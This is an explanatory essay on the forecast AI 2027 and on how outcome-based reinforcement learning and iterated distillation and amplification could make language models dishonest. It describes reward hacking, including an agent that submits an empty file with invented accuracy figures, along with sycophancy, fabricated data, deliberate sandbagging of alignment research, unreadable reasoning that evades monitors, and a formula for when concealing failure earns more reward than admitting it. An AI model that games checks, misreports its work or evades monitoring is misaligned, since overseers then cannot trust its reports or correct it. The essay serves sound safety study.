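# Amplification and outcome-based reinforcement learning as the source of dishonesty in AI 2027

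## What AI 2027 is and how language models are trained by reward

*AI 2027* is a fictional, month-by-month account of how artificial intelligence might overtake people at every mental task. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its increasingly capable models, from Agent-0 to Agent-5. In the ending the writers found most plausible, the later models escape human control and eventually kill almost everyone.

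Much of that outcome results from one training run in the spring of 2027. OpenBrain builds Agent-3 with what AI 2027 calls iterated distillation and amplification, plus a great deal of reinforcement learning on hard tasks, and gets a superb programmer that is honest only where somebody can check. Whether this kind of training would have that effect is a question about how training works, so one can examine it without taking a view on the scenario's dates or geopolitics.

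*AI 2027* presents its scenario as the writers' best guess, drawing on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that the team wrote down what it thought most likely on the large points, including misalignment, but then had to fill in specifics that were each improbable. For example, he recalled giving perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the exact set of goals that the AIs end up with. The broad claim about training is therefore best read as a real prediction, and the account of Agent-3's thoughts and goals as one guess among several.

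The year in the title has caused confusion. It was the writers' mode, the single year they thought most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and not their median, the date by which they gave even odds of its arrival. The median falls after the mode when a forecast has a long tail of later possibilities. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario was published and Lifland's was 2031, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

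### From predicting text to earning reward

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to make a slow program faster. A coding agent is a language model that can open files, run commands and edit code. How the agent responds depends on several layers of training.

The first stage of training is pretraining. A language model is a network that uses a huge number of adjustable values, called weights, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Developers run roughly an internet's worth of text through the network and adjust the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model learns a great deal about code this way, including how people talk about slow code, but it doesn't learn any particular habit of answering. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages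 of training, gives the example of a pretrained Llama model that received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Given the programmer's request, such a model might well continue with a second person on a forum complaining about the same bug.

Instruction training teaches a model to answer requests. Developers collect requests together with good responses and train the model to predict the responses token by token. In *AI 2027*, this stage also gives the model a basic personality and some "drives", including a tendency to present its results in the best possible light. OpenBrain has a written document, the Spec, that sets out how its models should behave, and it trains them to memorise the document and reason about it. Under the Spec, models should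 be honest, which includes not faking the completion of a task. *AI 2027* warns that a company can train a model on such a document but has no way to look inside the model and confirm that the training worked.

Until this point in training, the model has learned by imitation. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a task with no example answer to copy. A judge, which can be a program, a person or another AI, scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

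Most of the algorithms that developers use for this on language models are policy-gradient methods ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training). Lambert boils them down to one line:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $s_t$ for everything the agent has read and written so far, $a_t$ for the token it produced next, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability it gave that token. The term with the $\nabla$ is the direction of change in the weights that would make this token more probable in this situation. $\Psi_t$ is a number for how well things turned out. The weights move in that direction if $\Psi_t$ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

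For example, a model might make four attempts to speed up the slow program. A test scores each attempt 1 if the output is still right and the running time has halved, and 0 otherwise.

- Attempt A replaces a clumsy search with a better one and scores 1.
- Attempt B breaks the program and scores 0.
- Attempt C changes nothing that matters and scores 0.
- Attempt D recognises the input file that the test always uses, returns a stored answer for it, and scores 1.

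One common scheme subtracts the average of the other three scores from each attempt's score. A and D each get 1 − 1/3, or +2/3, while B and C each get −2/3. In its simplest form, the algorithm then applies that one number to every token of the attempt, including the edits, the comments and the closing message to the programmer. It therefore reinforces A and D equally, even though A improved the program and D recognised the test. If D ended with "I optimised the search routine", this update makes that sentence more likely too.

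A single update moves the weights very little, and over thousands of attempts much of the accidental reinforcement cancels out. If the judge never reads the closing message, a false message is reinforced no more on average than a true one that follows the same edit. But if the judge reads the message and scores it higher for sounding like success, the false message has an advantage, and training will reinforce it. Some algorithms assign credit to individual steps within an attempt. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the family that OpenBrain's methods belong to in the scenario, typically uses a second network to estimate how promising the situation is at each token. That network also learns from the scores, so the agent still isn't told why an attempt did well.

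### Rewarding the result or the steps

The running-time test is an outcome-based reward, which depends only on the final result and not on how the agent reached it. A process-based reward scores individual steps or decisions by how sound a judge finds them. For the slow program, a judge might separately score the agent's measurement of which function takes the most time before it changes any code, its choice of what to rewrite, and the rewrite itself.

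Developers can also train a model to do the scoring, and Lambert describes two kinds. An outcome reward model learns from labels for the final answer, copied onto every token of the attempt, so a faulty step is labeled "correct" if the attempt succeeds by luck. A process reward model learns from a label of correct, neutral or incorrect at the end of each step. Under process-based reward, attempt D loses marks at the step where the agent writes in the stored answer, but only if the judge notices. Scoring steps therefore depends on how well the judge understands the work, and somebody or something has to assess every step.

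Outcome-based reward works best on checkable tasks, whose results a judge can reliably mark right or wrong. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), lists typical checks such as unit tests that code passes or fails and mathematics answers that must match a known solution exactly. These checks need no human opinion, so they are cheap to run and hard to influence with flattery. Speeding up the slow program looks like a checkable task, since a computer can compare outputs and measure running time. But the programmer wants the program to run faster on next month's data as well, and the test measures speed only on the data available now.

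Reward hacking happens in that gap. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, defines it as getting a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the intended task. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks in which coding agents speed up software, includes a case close to attempt D. The agent left the test code alone, worked out how the test exercised the program, and rewrote the program to fit that use. This is not always clearly cheating, since a company that runs the same workload every night may want a program that fits only that workload. A reasonable check is to swap in equivalent data and see whether the program is still faster.

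Thaman also measured how often models take such shortcuts when an honest solution is available. Across 13 models, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly on top of a pretrained model. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same pretrained model but was then trained mainly on example responses, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages shortcuts, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways. The comparison is also weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because several of the other models had plenty of it and scored far lower than R1-Zero.

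One of the R1-Zero episodes goes a step beyond attempt D. The agent had to build and evaluate a small machine-learning model. It read the script that would check its submission, worked out that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. In its written reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". The agent hacked the reward and also concealed its failure by presenting it as a success. Reward hacking can occur without concealment, as when an agent tailors a program to the test and tells the programmer so.

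### Wrong, pleasing or dishonest

Suppose the agent falsely reports that the program now runs five times faster. The agent may be mistaken, because it timed the program only once, on a machine that still had the data in memory, and measured a fivefold speedup. It may be showing what researchers call sycophancy, the habit of saying what pleases, by agreeing with a programmer who had said they were sure the new search routine would work. Or its own log may show no improvement, and the agent is knowingly giving a false impression.

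To distinguish lies from errors, a tester needs evidence of what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats the answer a model gives consistently without pressure as its belief. The test first puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false, then asks about the same fact several times without pressure. A false unpressured answer counts as an inaccuracy, and a statement under pressure that contradicts the unpressured answer counts as a lie. Among 27 models, those trained with more compute were more accurate but, if anything, less honest. The method counts only false statements and ignores what a model leaves out, a limitation that matters for agents.

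A similar comparison can detect sycophancy. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a version in which a model first answers science and mathematics questions with no context, then gets the same questions from a user who claims a relevant doctorate and states a preferred answer. Switching to the user's answer indicates sycophancy, whereas agreement alone could mean that the user was right.

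At least in the twelve openly available models examined in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026), sycophancy often involves registering an error and agreeing anyway. The paper found that the same few components carry a "this statement is wrong" signal both when a model assesses a claim by itself and when a user pushes it to agree. Switching those components off in one small model raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but barely changed its factual accuracy. Sycophancy can therefore be a form of dishonesty, even if its motive seems friendly.

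Tests of a model's outward behaviour cannot prove that it intends to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, accept that behaviour is enough to measure sycophancy, but argue that identifying strategic deception, which means trying to cause a false belief in order to get something, requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals. They compare it with a dog that whines at the door as though it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or may only have learned that whining opens doors. An experimenter can vary the situation, for instance by having the owner look sceptical, but this gives evidence, not proof. Even comparing a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral prompts can mislead, since a prompt sometimes changes what the model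 takes to be true.

A usable definition of dishonesty for a trained model therefore leaves out motive. A model is dishonest when it gives a false impression, through a false statement or silence about a failure, and its own answers to neutral prompts or its own record of the work contradict that impression. An outside test can often distinguish such a contradiction from an honest mistake, and can show that a model changes its answer to match the user's opinion. The same test usually cannot settle whether the model planned to deceive or only repeated what had earned reward.

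*AI 2027* claims that OpenBrain's models never properly absorb the Spec because "being perfectly honest all the time wasn't what led to the highest scores". Outside a narrow range of checkable tasks, the training cannot distinguish honest claims from claims that only look honest, so Agent-3 ends up honest only about things the training can verify.

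## Agent-3 and Agent-4: how the scenario trains them and how they become dishonest

OpenBrain's models flatter people and hide failures well before the company discovers the training method behind Agent-3. Agent-1, which OpenBrain finishes training in late 2025, often tells researchers what they want to hear. In a few rigged demonstrations, to get better ratings, it also hides evidence that it failed at a task. Any explanation of the later dishonesty has to account for this earlier behavior. This section therefore takes the models in turn and describes what earned reward, who judged it, what the company copied into the next model, and how honesty changed.

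A footnote in *AI 2027* gives made-up citations as a simple example. Raters rewarded claims more when they came with citations, so the model learned to cite sources for scholarly claims and invented them where none existed. *AI 2027* cites research on models' internal activity suggesting that some models know the citation is fake, although people usually call this hallucination and treat it as an innocent mistake. In effect, the raters had rewarded the presence of a reference, which is quicker to check than whether the source exists.

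### How OpenBrain builds Agent-3

In January 2027, OpenBrain is training Agent-2 partly on large amounts of synthetic data, which models generate and the company evaluates and filters. AI 2027 gives the example of rejection sampling, in which a model makes many attempts and the developers train only on those that pass a check. OpenBrain also pays people to record themselves working through long tasks. AI 2027 estimates that this costs about $4 billion a year (20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour). The company runs reinforcement learning almost continuously on video games, coding challenges and research tasks. Agent-2 never finishes training, because each day the company updates its weights with data that the previous day's version generated.

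By March, OpenBrain is already feeding its models' output back into training. Three datacenters full of Agent-2 copies produce synthetic data, and another two update the weights. Thousands of Agent-2 copies also work as automated researchers, and that month they help the company make two large advances. One lets a model reason in long lists of numbers instead of text. The other, which *AI 2027* calls iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a more efficient way of learning from solutions that took a lot of effort to produce.

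IDA starts with a model, $M_0$. The company spends far more computing than usual on each task, by letting the model think longer or running many copies in parallel, and puts similar effort into evaluating the results and keeping the best. The whole expensive system is $\mathrm{Amp}(M_0)$. The company then trains a new model, $M_1$, to reach the same results faster and more cheaply, and repeats the procedure:

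$$M_0 \rightarrow \mathrm{Amp}(M_0) \rightarrow M_1 \rightarrow \mathrm{Amp}(M_1) \rightarrow M_2 \rightarrow \cdots$$

To see why this could work, suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem one time in ten, and a test reliably recognises a correct solution. If the model makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. Training on the successful attempts might raise the model's success rate on a single attempt to, say, three in ten, and the next round starts from there. This depends on the test, because without some way to recognise a good attempt, choosing one of the 20 at random is no better than making a single attempt.

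For Agent-3, amplification means thinking for longer, using tools and consulting other AIs. Along the way, the model often notices a mistake or has a new idea. This produces many recorded research attempts, each labelled as a success or a failure. On checkable tasks, OpenBrain also has the model make many attempts and keeps the best ones. In the distillation step, OpenBrain uses policy-gradient algorithms to train Agent-3 to reach in one step a conclusion that previously took a lot of thinking.

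In the general description of IDA, the new model imitates the amplified one, whereas Agent-3 learns by reinforcement. A model that only imitates will copy whatever is in the records, including a false sentence in an otherwise successful attempt. With reinforcement learning, a judge's scores also determine which behaviour becomes more likely. OpenBrain therefore relies on judges twice, first to select the best attempts and then to set the reward, and a report that fools the first judge will probably fool a similar second one. This conclusion follows from the procedure AI 2027 describes, though the scenario doesn't state it.

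### From marked answers to impressive research

AI 2027 cites AlphaGo as a precedent for IDA. AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, where the rules determine who has won. AI 2027 notes that early versions of IDA had worked for years on math and coding problems with clear answers, because the methods for amplifying a model often need a reliable signal of accuracy. In the scenario, models become good enough at judging more subjective things, such as the quality of a piece of work, for OpenBrain to use the same loop on tasks without an answer key.

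*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a companion document to the scenario, describes a reward process that is almost entirely automatic. Some tasks are clearly checkable, and AIs evaluate the others. About 95% of the research effort and experimental computing goes into making the models more capable at these tasks. A small part goes into alignment, including AI judges that score a model's actions and reasoning against the Spec. But the Spec often has little bearing on computer use or AI research. It matters mainly for a small portion of training tasks that resemble chatbot conversations or involve harmful requests.

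Once Agent-3 has automated coding, OpenBrain can quickly build training tasks for the model's weaker skills, such as deciding which research is worth doing and coordinating large teams. Earlier tasks gave the model some computing hardware and instructions for experiments, then evaluated it as though it were a machine-learning engineer. The new tasks give it a few hundred graphics processors, an internet connection and research challenges to work on with a thousand other copies. The instructions end with, "The more impressive it is, the higher your score."

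A research result can impress a judge because it is important and true, or because it is well presented. A judge could often check the earlier engineering tasks by running the code. It is much harder to tell whether a thousand copies of the model have made real progress on an open question, so an overstated result may score as well as a sound one.

The scenario therefore needs AI judges that assess work well enough for training on their scores to produce real ability, but miss exaggeration often enough that exaggerating raises a model's scores. A judge that picks the better of two pieces of work 80% of the time will, over thousands of comparisons, push a model towards better work. But if its mistakes usually favour the more confident write-up, training will also push the model towards confident write-ups. AI 2027 assumes a consistent bias of this kind without demonstrating it. The assumption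 is plausible, because a judge can often assess the quality of work from the work itself, but to assess honesty it also needs to know what the model had reason to believe.

### Agent-3's honesty record

In April 2027, OpenBrain's safety team tries to align Agent-3. Like its predecessors, Agent-3 tends to flatter people with small untruths and hide signs that it has failed, but it is much better at both. It sometimes makes dull experimental results look exciting with statistical tricks that human scientists also use, such as p-hacking (trying many analyses and reporting the one that happens to look significant). Before its honesty training begins, it sometimes fabricates data entirely.

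As training continues, the team sees fewer of these incidents. *AI 2027* leaves open whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying, and the team cannot tell which from the number of incidents it sees. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 reports contain a deliberate falsehood and reviewers catch half of them, so they find 10. After honesty training, they find 2. That could mean that only 4 reports are now false and reviewers still catch half, or that 20 are still false and reviewers catch one in ten. Training that penalises only the lies reviewers catch could produce either result, or a mixture of the two.

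OpenBrain could learn more by taking a random sample of reports from before and after the training and rechecking them far more thoroughly than usual. But people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one day. Agent-2 helps keep the human monitors' workload manageable, though using it widens the gap in ability between the supervisor and the model it supervises.

The safety team also has a test that takes less work. When an experiment is too complicated for Agent-2 to follow, the supervisor can ask Agent-3 to carry it out, then wipe Agent-3's memory and present the same experiment as an intellectual puzzle with no larger purpose. It can also present the same plan first as OpenBrain's work and then as a competitor's. Any difference in the answers is reported to a human. This resembles the tests for sycophancy and lying that compare a model's answers with and without pressure.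 It would expose an answer that depends on how the task is presented, but not a false answer that Agent-3 gives every time.

After months of testing, Agent-3 passes the honesty tests on well-defined machine-learning tasks, where researchers can easily tell honest answers from dishonest ones and train accordingly. On more philosophical questions, it is still sycophantic and says what users want to hear. When asked about politics, it repeats the median view of news sources and educated elites, unless it knows the user believes something else, in which case it agrees with the user.

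Agent-3's opinion of the AI race is harder to classify as honest or dishonest. It tells OpenBrain's staff that there are serious theoretical concerns but that current methods seem to be working well so far, which is close to the company's own position. AI 2027 allows that Agent-3 may have no true assessment of such questions. If so, it is repeating the company's view without hiding one of its own, and the fabricated data is much better evidence of dishonesty.

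### What happens to the word "honest"

*AI 2027* also describes what happens inside the model, in an account the writers call "best-guess speculation". During pretraining, the network learns to predict text by many different people, so it develops machinery for simulating any author, and a prompt can select which one. Alignment training then fixes that choice, so the model acts as one character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant made by OpenBrain. At this stage the training works, and the model has an honest identity.

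Agency training comes next. Kokotajlo defines it as a large amount of reinforcement learning on tasks in which the model works by itself for half an hour or more. He calls the training behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 a "baby version" of it. In the scenario, agency training gradually damages the model's honest identity in several ways.

The first is a change in what "honest" means. A statement may stop counting as dishonest if it is only a convenient turn of phrase, or if the model isn't sure whether it is true. For example, suppose a new method beats the old one in three runs out of five, and Agent-3 reports that it "outperforms the baseline". A strict reading of honesty would require Agent-3 to mention the other two runs, but a looser one lets it leave them out, which makes the report more impressive. Kokotajlo points out that even a short rule such as "Always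 be honest" leaves room for this. The rule doesn't settle whether white lies or technically true but misleading statements are allowed. A flexible interpretation may help the model finish tasks more efficiently and get higher ratings.

Agency training can also change how the model trades its values off against each other without changing what those values mean. The model might reason that its identity is to be helpful, harmless and honest, not only honest, so it is allowed to lie when a task requires it. AI 2027 supposes that the same model would have rejected this reasoning before agency training.

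The third kind of damage turns a means into an end. A model that wants to be a good assistant will at first gather information, accumulate resources, and impress and flatter people because doing so helps it be a good assistant. But working through that justification every time takes computation and occasionally gets in the way, so training gradually removes it, and the model goes on doing these things for their own sake.

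Several other outcomes are possible when training rewards behaviour that conflicts with a model's principles. Kokotajlo compares the model to people and companies in the same position. An employee who believes in a cause may learn not to think about whether the company serves it, because disagreeing with managers is stressful. An engineer who considers the US military unethical may change their mind after a defence contractor offers them a lucrative job. A model could similarly keep its definition of honesty but learn to avoid certain questions, or come to believe whatever is convenient. Its principles may also stay the same. Training changes the weights in small steps, and those steps may never lead from an honest model to a less honest one that scores higher. The model would then become more capable while staying equally honest.

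The analogies make the account easy to imagine, but they are weak evidence about neural networks. An experiment that Kokotajlo describes is more direct evidence, although it is a toy example. Researchers trained a tiny network to find cheese in a maze, and during training they always put the cheese in the top right area. When they moved it, the network went past the cheese to the top right corner. Both "find the cheese" and "go to the corner" had earned full reward in training, so the reward could not determine which one the network learned. The same problem arises with "be honest" and "appear honest to the judge" wherever the judge cannot tell them apart. The experiment doesn't show which of these a large language model would learn, particularly one that had already learned the meaning of "honest" well during pretraining.

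The account also fits awkwardly with the main narrative's description of April. In the psychological story, alignment training gives Agent-3 an honest identity before agency training begins, but in the main narrative, Agent-3 fabricates data before its honesty training starts. The April training could be a second round, meant to repair damage that agency training had already done, but this explanation isn't in the text.

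### From a bad habit to a plan

Agent-4, which arrives in September 2027, starts as a copy of Agent-3, so it inherits Agent-3's loosened idea of honesty. OpenBrain then trains it much more, with huge teams of copies working on long and varied tasks, mostly in simulations but sometimes in real AI research. Copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 judge how well the teams do and whether they behave properly, including whether they say the right things about politics and moral dilemmas. These judgments help determine the reward.

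Agent-3 is badly placed to judge Agent-4, which is more capable, can make itself look good to Agent-3, and reasons in an internal language that Agent-3 cannot read. A footnote in *AI 2027* adds that Agent-3 has had plenty of training in making AI more capable but hardly any in alignment research, which is inherently harder to train. Agent-3 has also learned to agree with the company's optimistic view of safety, which makes it a weaker check on Agent-4.

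By the end of this training, Agent-4's main drives are things like writing working code, spotting problems quickly, and gaining knowledge and power. AI 2027 compares it to a chief executive who wants to make a profit and obeys regulations only as far as necessary. The collective of Agent-4 copies understands that its goals differ from OpenBrain's. It deliberately does poor work on the small fraction of alignment research that might fix or expose the problem. In the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing, it also pretends that its research is too complicated for people to understand and gives them needlessly confusing explanations.

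Agent-4's dishonesty goes well beyond Agent-3's. Agent-3 exaggerates because exaggeration has tended to earn reward, which requires no long-term goal. Agent-4 lies to protect its plan to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the Spec. Reward for looking good explains the exaggeration fairly directly. To explain the plan, the scenario must also assume that training produces stable goals that conflict with OpenBrain's, and that the model reasons about how to protect them.

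OpenBrain at first has only indirect evidence that Agent-4 is dishonest. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies perform better on some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do badly. Detectors trained on Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to, but they give false alarms. In the slowdown ending, researchers get better evidence by isolating frozen versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and asking each the same detailed questions about its earlier research. The versions cannot coordinate, so they tell contradictory lies.

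### Whether the scenario blames IDA

*AI 2027* presents IDA as a breakthrough in capability and does not mention it when explaining why Agent-4 is misaligned or how the honest identity changes. It attributes the dishonesty to two features of the training: most of it rewarded success at difficult tasks, and the small part aimed at honesty worked only on checkable claims. Both could exist without IDA, and in the story they do. Before IDA, Agent-1 already flatters researchers and, to get better ratings, hides that it failed a task.

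IDA could still make the problem worse, though this is an inference from the procedure. It produces far more attempts, so the judge is more likely to see one that exploits a weakness in its judgment. Training then builds the resulting habits into the model, which no longer needs 20 attempts to produce a misleading report. The new model generates the next round of data. As OpenBrain extends IDA to work that only an AI can judge, a growing share of the training takes place where checks on honesty are weakest.

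Amplification can also help honesty. Agent-3 often notices its own mistakes when it thinks for longer, and a judge with more time and better tools should catch more false claims. If OpenBrain kept the attempts in which Agent-3 admitted an error and rewarded the admission, the same loop could train the model to admit errors quickly and with little compute. IDA's effect on honesty therefore depends on what the judges reward, which in the scenario is impressive results.

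### How confident the writers were

Kokotajlo lists several kinds of goal that a model like Agent-3 might have, with separate estimates from himself, Larsen and Lifland of the probability that each kind features prominently in a true account of what drives the model's behaviour. A model can have several kinds of goal at once, so each person's estimates add up to more than 100%.

| What drives Agent-3's behaviour | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
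|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The Spec as written | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward, or a high score | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with reward in training, or are useful for almost any goal | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Different goals in different situations | 80% | 90% | 80% |
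| Several goals weighed against each other | 40% | 90% | 80% |

Agent-3 in the scenario has a distorted version of the Spec, so it falls in the third row. Kokotajlo gave that row 70% and Larsen gave it 40%. They disagreed even more about whether the model would care about reward itself. The argument that it would is that a model with any other aim will sometimes score lower than one that aims at reward, so training should keep correcting it. Kokotajlo also argues the other side, that another aim may conflict with reward too rarely during training to matter, and that most people don't become obsessed with whatever reinforces their behaviour. A careful safety team could also look for a reward-seeking model by offering it a large reward for plainly violating the Spec.

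All three writers assigned at least an 80% probability to the model having different goals in different situations, and they agreed on this more than on any particular goal. Kokotajlo describes a model that sees itself as an honest assistant and obeys the Spec in the 5% of cases where the rules are explicit and unambiguous. In the other 95%, it has persuaded itself that the best way to follow the Spec is to do whatever earns reward. This is close to Agent-3's pattern of being honest where somebody can check.

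In the August 2026 interview on AXRP, Lifland said the team developed its misalignment story over a few whiteboard sessions, where they tried to work out what goals the AI had at each point and why. In the story they settled on, the AI at first isn't capable enough for its goals to matter much. It then becomes sycophantic, though not necessarily consciously, because training rewards things that sound good. Later it develops drives that conflict with what people want. The company notices and tries to train these drives out but doesn't quite succeed, and eventually the AI actively thinks about how to deceive people.

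The team had no forecasting model for alignment comparable to those it built for timelines. When asked how the team decided that the AI would be misaligned, Lifland said this was probably its median view at the start, and that such views are hard to change. He said he was generally confused about the chance that alignment would go well. He also recalled that Kokotajlo expected an aligned AI to follow the Spec, while Lifland leaned towards it following the developers' intentions. The table shows only part of this disagreement, since Lifland gave each possibility 40%.

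Lifland gave roughly a 10 or 20% chance to the exact goals in the story, where AIs come to value knowledge, resources and power for their own sake, as Agent-4 does. That is compatible with the 50% he gave to the fifth row, which concerns Agent-3 and covers a much broader set of goals. The estimates were judgments by people who already expected trouble, and they aren't independent evidence that training would make a model dishonest.

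### Unreadable reasoning and the slowdown ending

The second breakthrough of March 2027 makes dishonesty harder to detect. In an ordinary language model, the later layers can send information back to the earlier layers only by writing a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 16.6 bits ($\log_2 100{,}000$). *AI 2027* describes a model that instead sends back its internal state, a list of several thousand numbers that may carry over 1,000 times more information. *AI 2027* calls this "neuralese" because people cannot read it. Agent-3's long-term memory uses the same kind of data.

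Neuralese takes away a record that could expose a lie, though it doesn't itself reward lying. OpenAI caught one of its models cheating on its training tasks partly because the model had written "let's hack" in its reasoning. With Agent-3, researchers have to either try to decipher the neuralese with limited tools or ask the model to translate its thoughts, which means trusting the model whose honesty is in doubt.

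The writers said in April 2025 that, as far as they knew, no leading company had put neuralese into its most advanced models. They guessed that the gains were too small to justify slower training, since a model that needs its previous internal state has to process tokens one at a time. Even without neuralese, they wrote, models' reasoning might become harder to monitor if models learned to think in efficient artificial languages, or if developers trained written reasoning to look nice until it no longer revealed much. The writers expected misalignment to be much easier to notice, and the story to be more optimistic, if AIs still reasoned in mostly faithful English when they began to automate AI research.

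In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds Safer-1 from Agent-2's pretraining, without neuralese, so the new model has to reason in English. The company doesn't train the model's thoughts to look nice, and other systems paraphrase its text to make hidden messages difficult. For large tasks, separate copies of Safer-1 make the plan, explain it and carry it out. Because of these changes, Safer-1 speeds up AI research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

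In *AI 2027*, Safer-1 is still misaligned because its training tasks are largely the same as before and still encourage deception. Although it is still dishonest, it is safer to use because people can now read its reasoning and would quickly notice any substantial plotting.

To get an honest model, OpenBrain tries many training methods on Safer-1, reads the resulting models' thoughts to see which parts of the Spec they have absorbed, and repeats the process until it arrives at Safer-2. The new method rewards the right goals and principles instead of the appearance of them. OpenBrain doesn't train directly on the model's thoughts, but it does discard methods that produce bad ones, so with enough attempts it could select a method that produces good-looking thoughts in a misaligned model. This selection pressure is much weaker than in reinforcement learning, because people make a limited number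 of choices and no algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the thoughts.

AI 2027 gives a partial list of what the better training might include. OpenBrain could limit what the model knows about its own situation during some of the training, so that it has fewer chances to fake good behaviour. It could have AIs debate each other, to make the truth easier to reward, and deliberately search for situations in which the model behaves badly. It could also raise the share of computing used for alignment training from 1% to, for example, 40%. Dropping IDA is not on the list. AI 2027 says that its slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment, and it doesn't explain which of these changes makes Safer-2 honest.

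## Why rewarding results could reward lying: the argument with numbers

The argument behind Agent-3's dishonesty needs very little of the plot of *AI 2027*. It has five premises:

1. Models often fail at hard tasks.
2. The judge sometimes passes a concealed failure as a success.
3. An honest report of failure earns less than a success.
4. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high score.
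5. A habit that a model learns this way carries over to new situations.

A developer can in principle measure the first three, because they describe the tasks and the judge. Most of the disagreement is about the last two, which are claims about how neural networks learn.

### Where the argument comes from

Kokotajlo describes Agent-3's training as similar to that in Ajeya Cotra's essay *Without specific countermeasures* (2022). The essay imagines a company, Magma, that uses reinforcement learning to train a model called Alex on a wide range of computer tasks, from chess to business advice. People decide much of the reward, though they sometimes defer to an automatic score. Magma wants Alex to be honest and penalises the lies it finds. But Alex learns a great deal about its own training, including the biases of the people who rate it. Cotra argues that such a model scores highest by "playing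 the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible and knowingly disregarding what Magma wanted wherever that conflicts with reward.

Concealed failure is one case of a wider problem, in which the judge rewards a false statement more than a true one. The problem can also arise without any failure, when the raters are wrong about something and Alex knows better. The true answer will then predictably earn less reward than the one they believe. Cotra's essay asks the reader to imagine the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s, and Alex discovering that the Earth goes round the Sun.

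Magma could hire more thoughtful raters, ask Alex to justify its choices, or set traps in which lying seems to earn more reward and then penalise the lie. Cotra expects these measures to remove the bad behaviour that researchers can detect. She doesn't expect them to stop Alex playing the game, because the lies that earn reward would then be the ones that thoughtful raters miss. Honesty could at best earn as much reward as playing the game, and only if the training contained no situation in which Alex could see that dishonesty would earn more.

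The essay then predicts an AI takeover, assuming that companies race ahead with only basic precautions and that this kind of training scales to very powerful models. The point about honesty doesn't depend on that prediction. Cotra compares much of Alex's manipulation in the laboratory to what employees, advertisers and politicians do all the time, and says it wouldn't be catastrophic by itself.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) connects the same worry to results in machine learning. It cites a system trained with human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. The system instead learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grasp, and the human supervisors rewarded it. The paper also suggests that a model might p-hack or falsify data if its reward depended on producing novel scientific findings,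 and Agent-3 does both in AI 2027.

### When concealing a failure pays

Let a genuine success earn 1. After a failure, the model can admit it, which earns $h$, or present the failure as a success. The judge catches a concealed failure with probability $c$ and deducts $p$. Otherwise the concealed failure earns 1. On average, concealment earns $(1-c) - cp$, so it beats honesty when

$$c < \frac{1-h}{1+p}$$

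| Reward for admitting failure ($h$) | Penalty for a detected fake ($p$) | Concealment pays if the judge catches fewer than |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 7 | 10% |

The first row shows a plain pass-or-fail reward. A model gets nothing if it admits failure and nothing if the judge detects its fake, so it loses nothing by trying to fake a result. This applies only where the judge reads the model's report.

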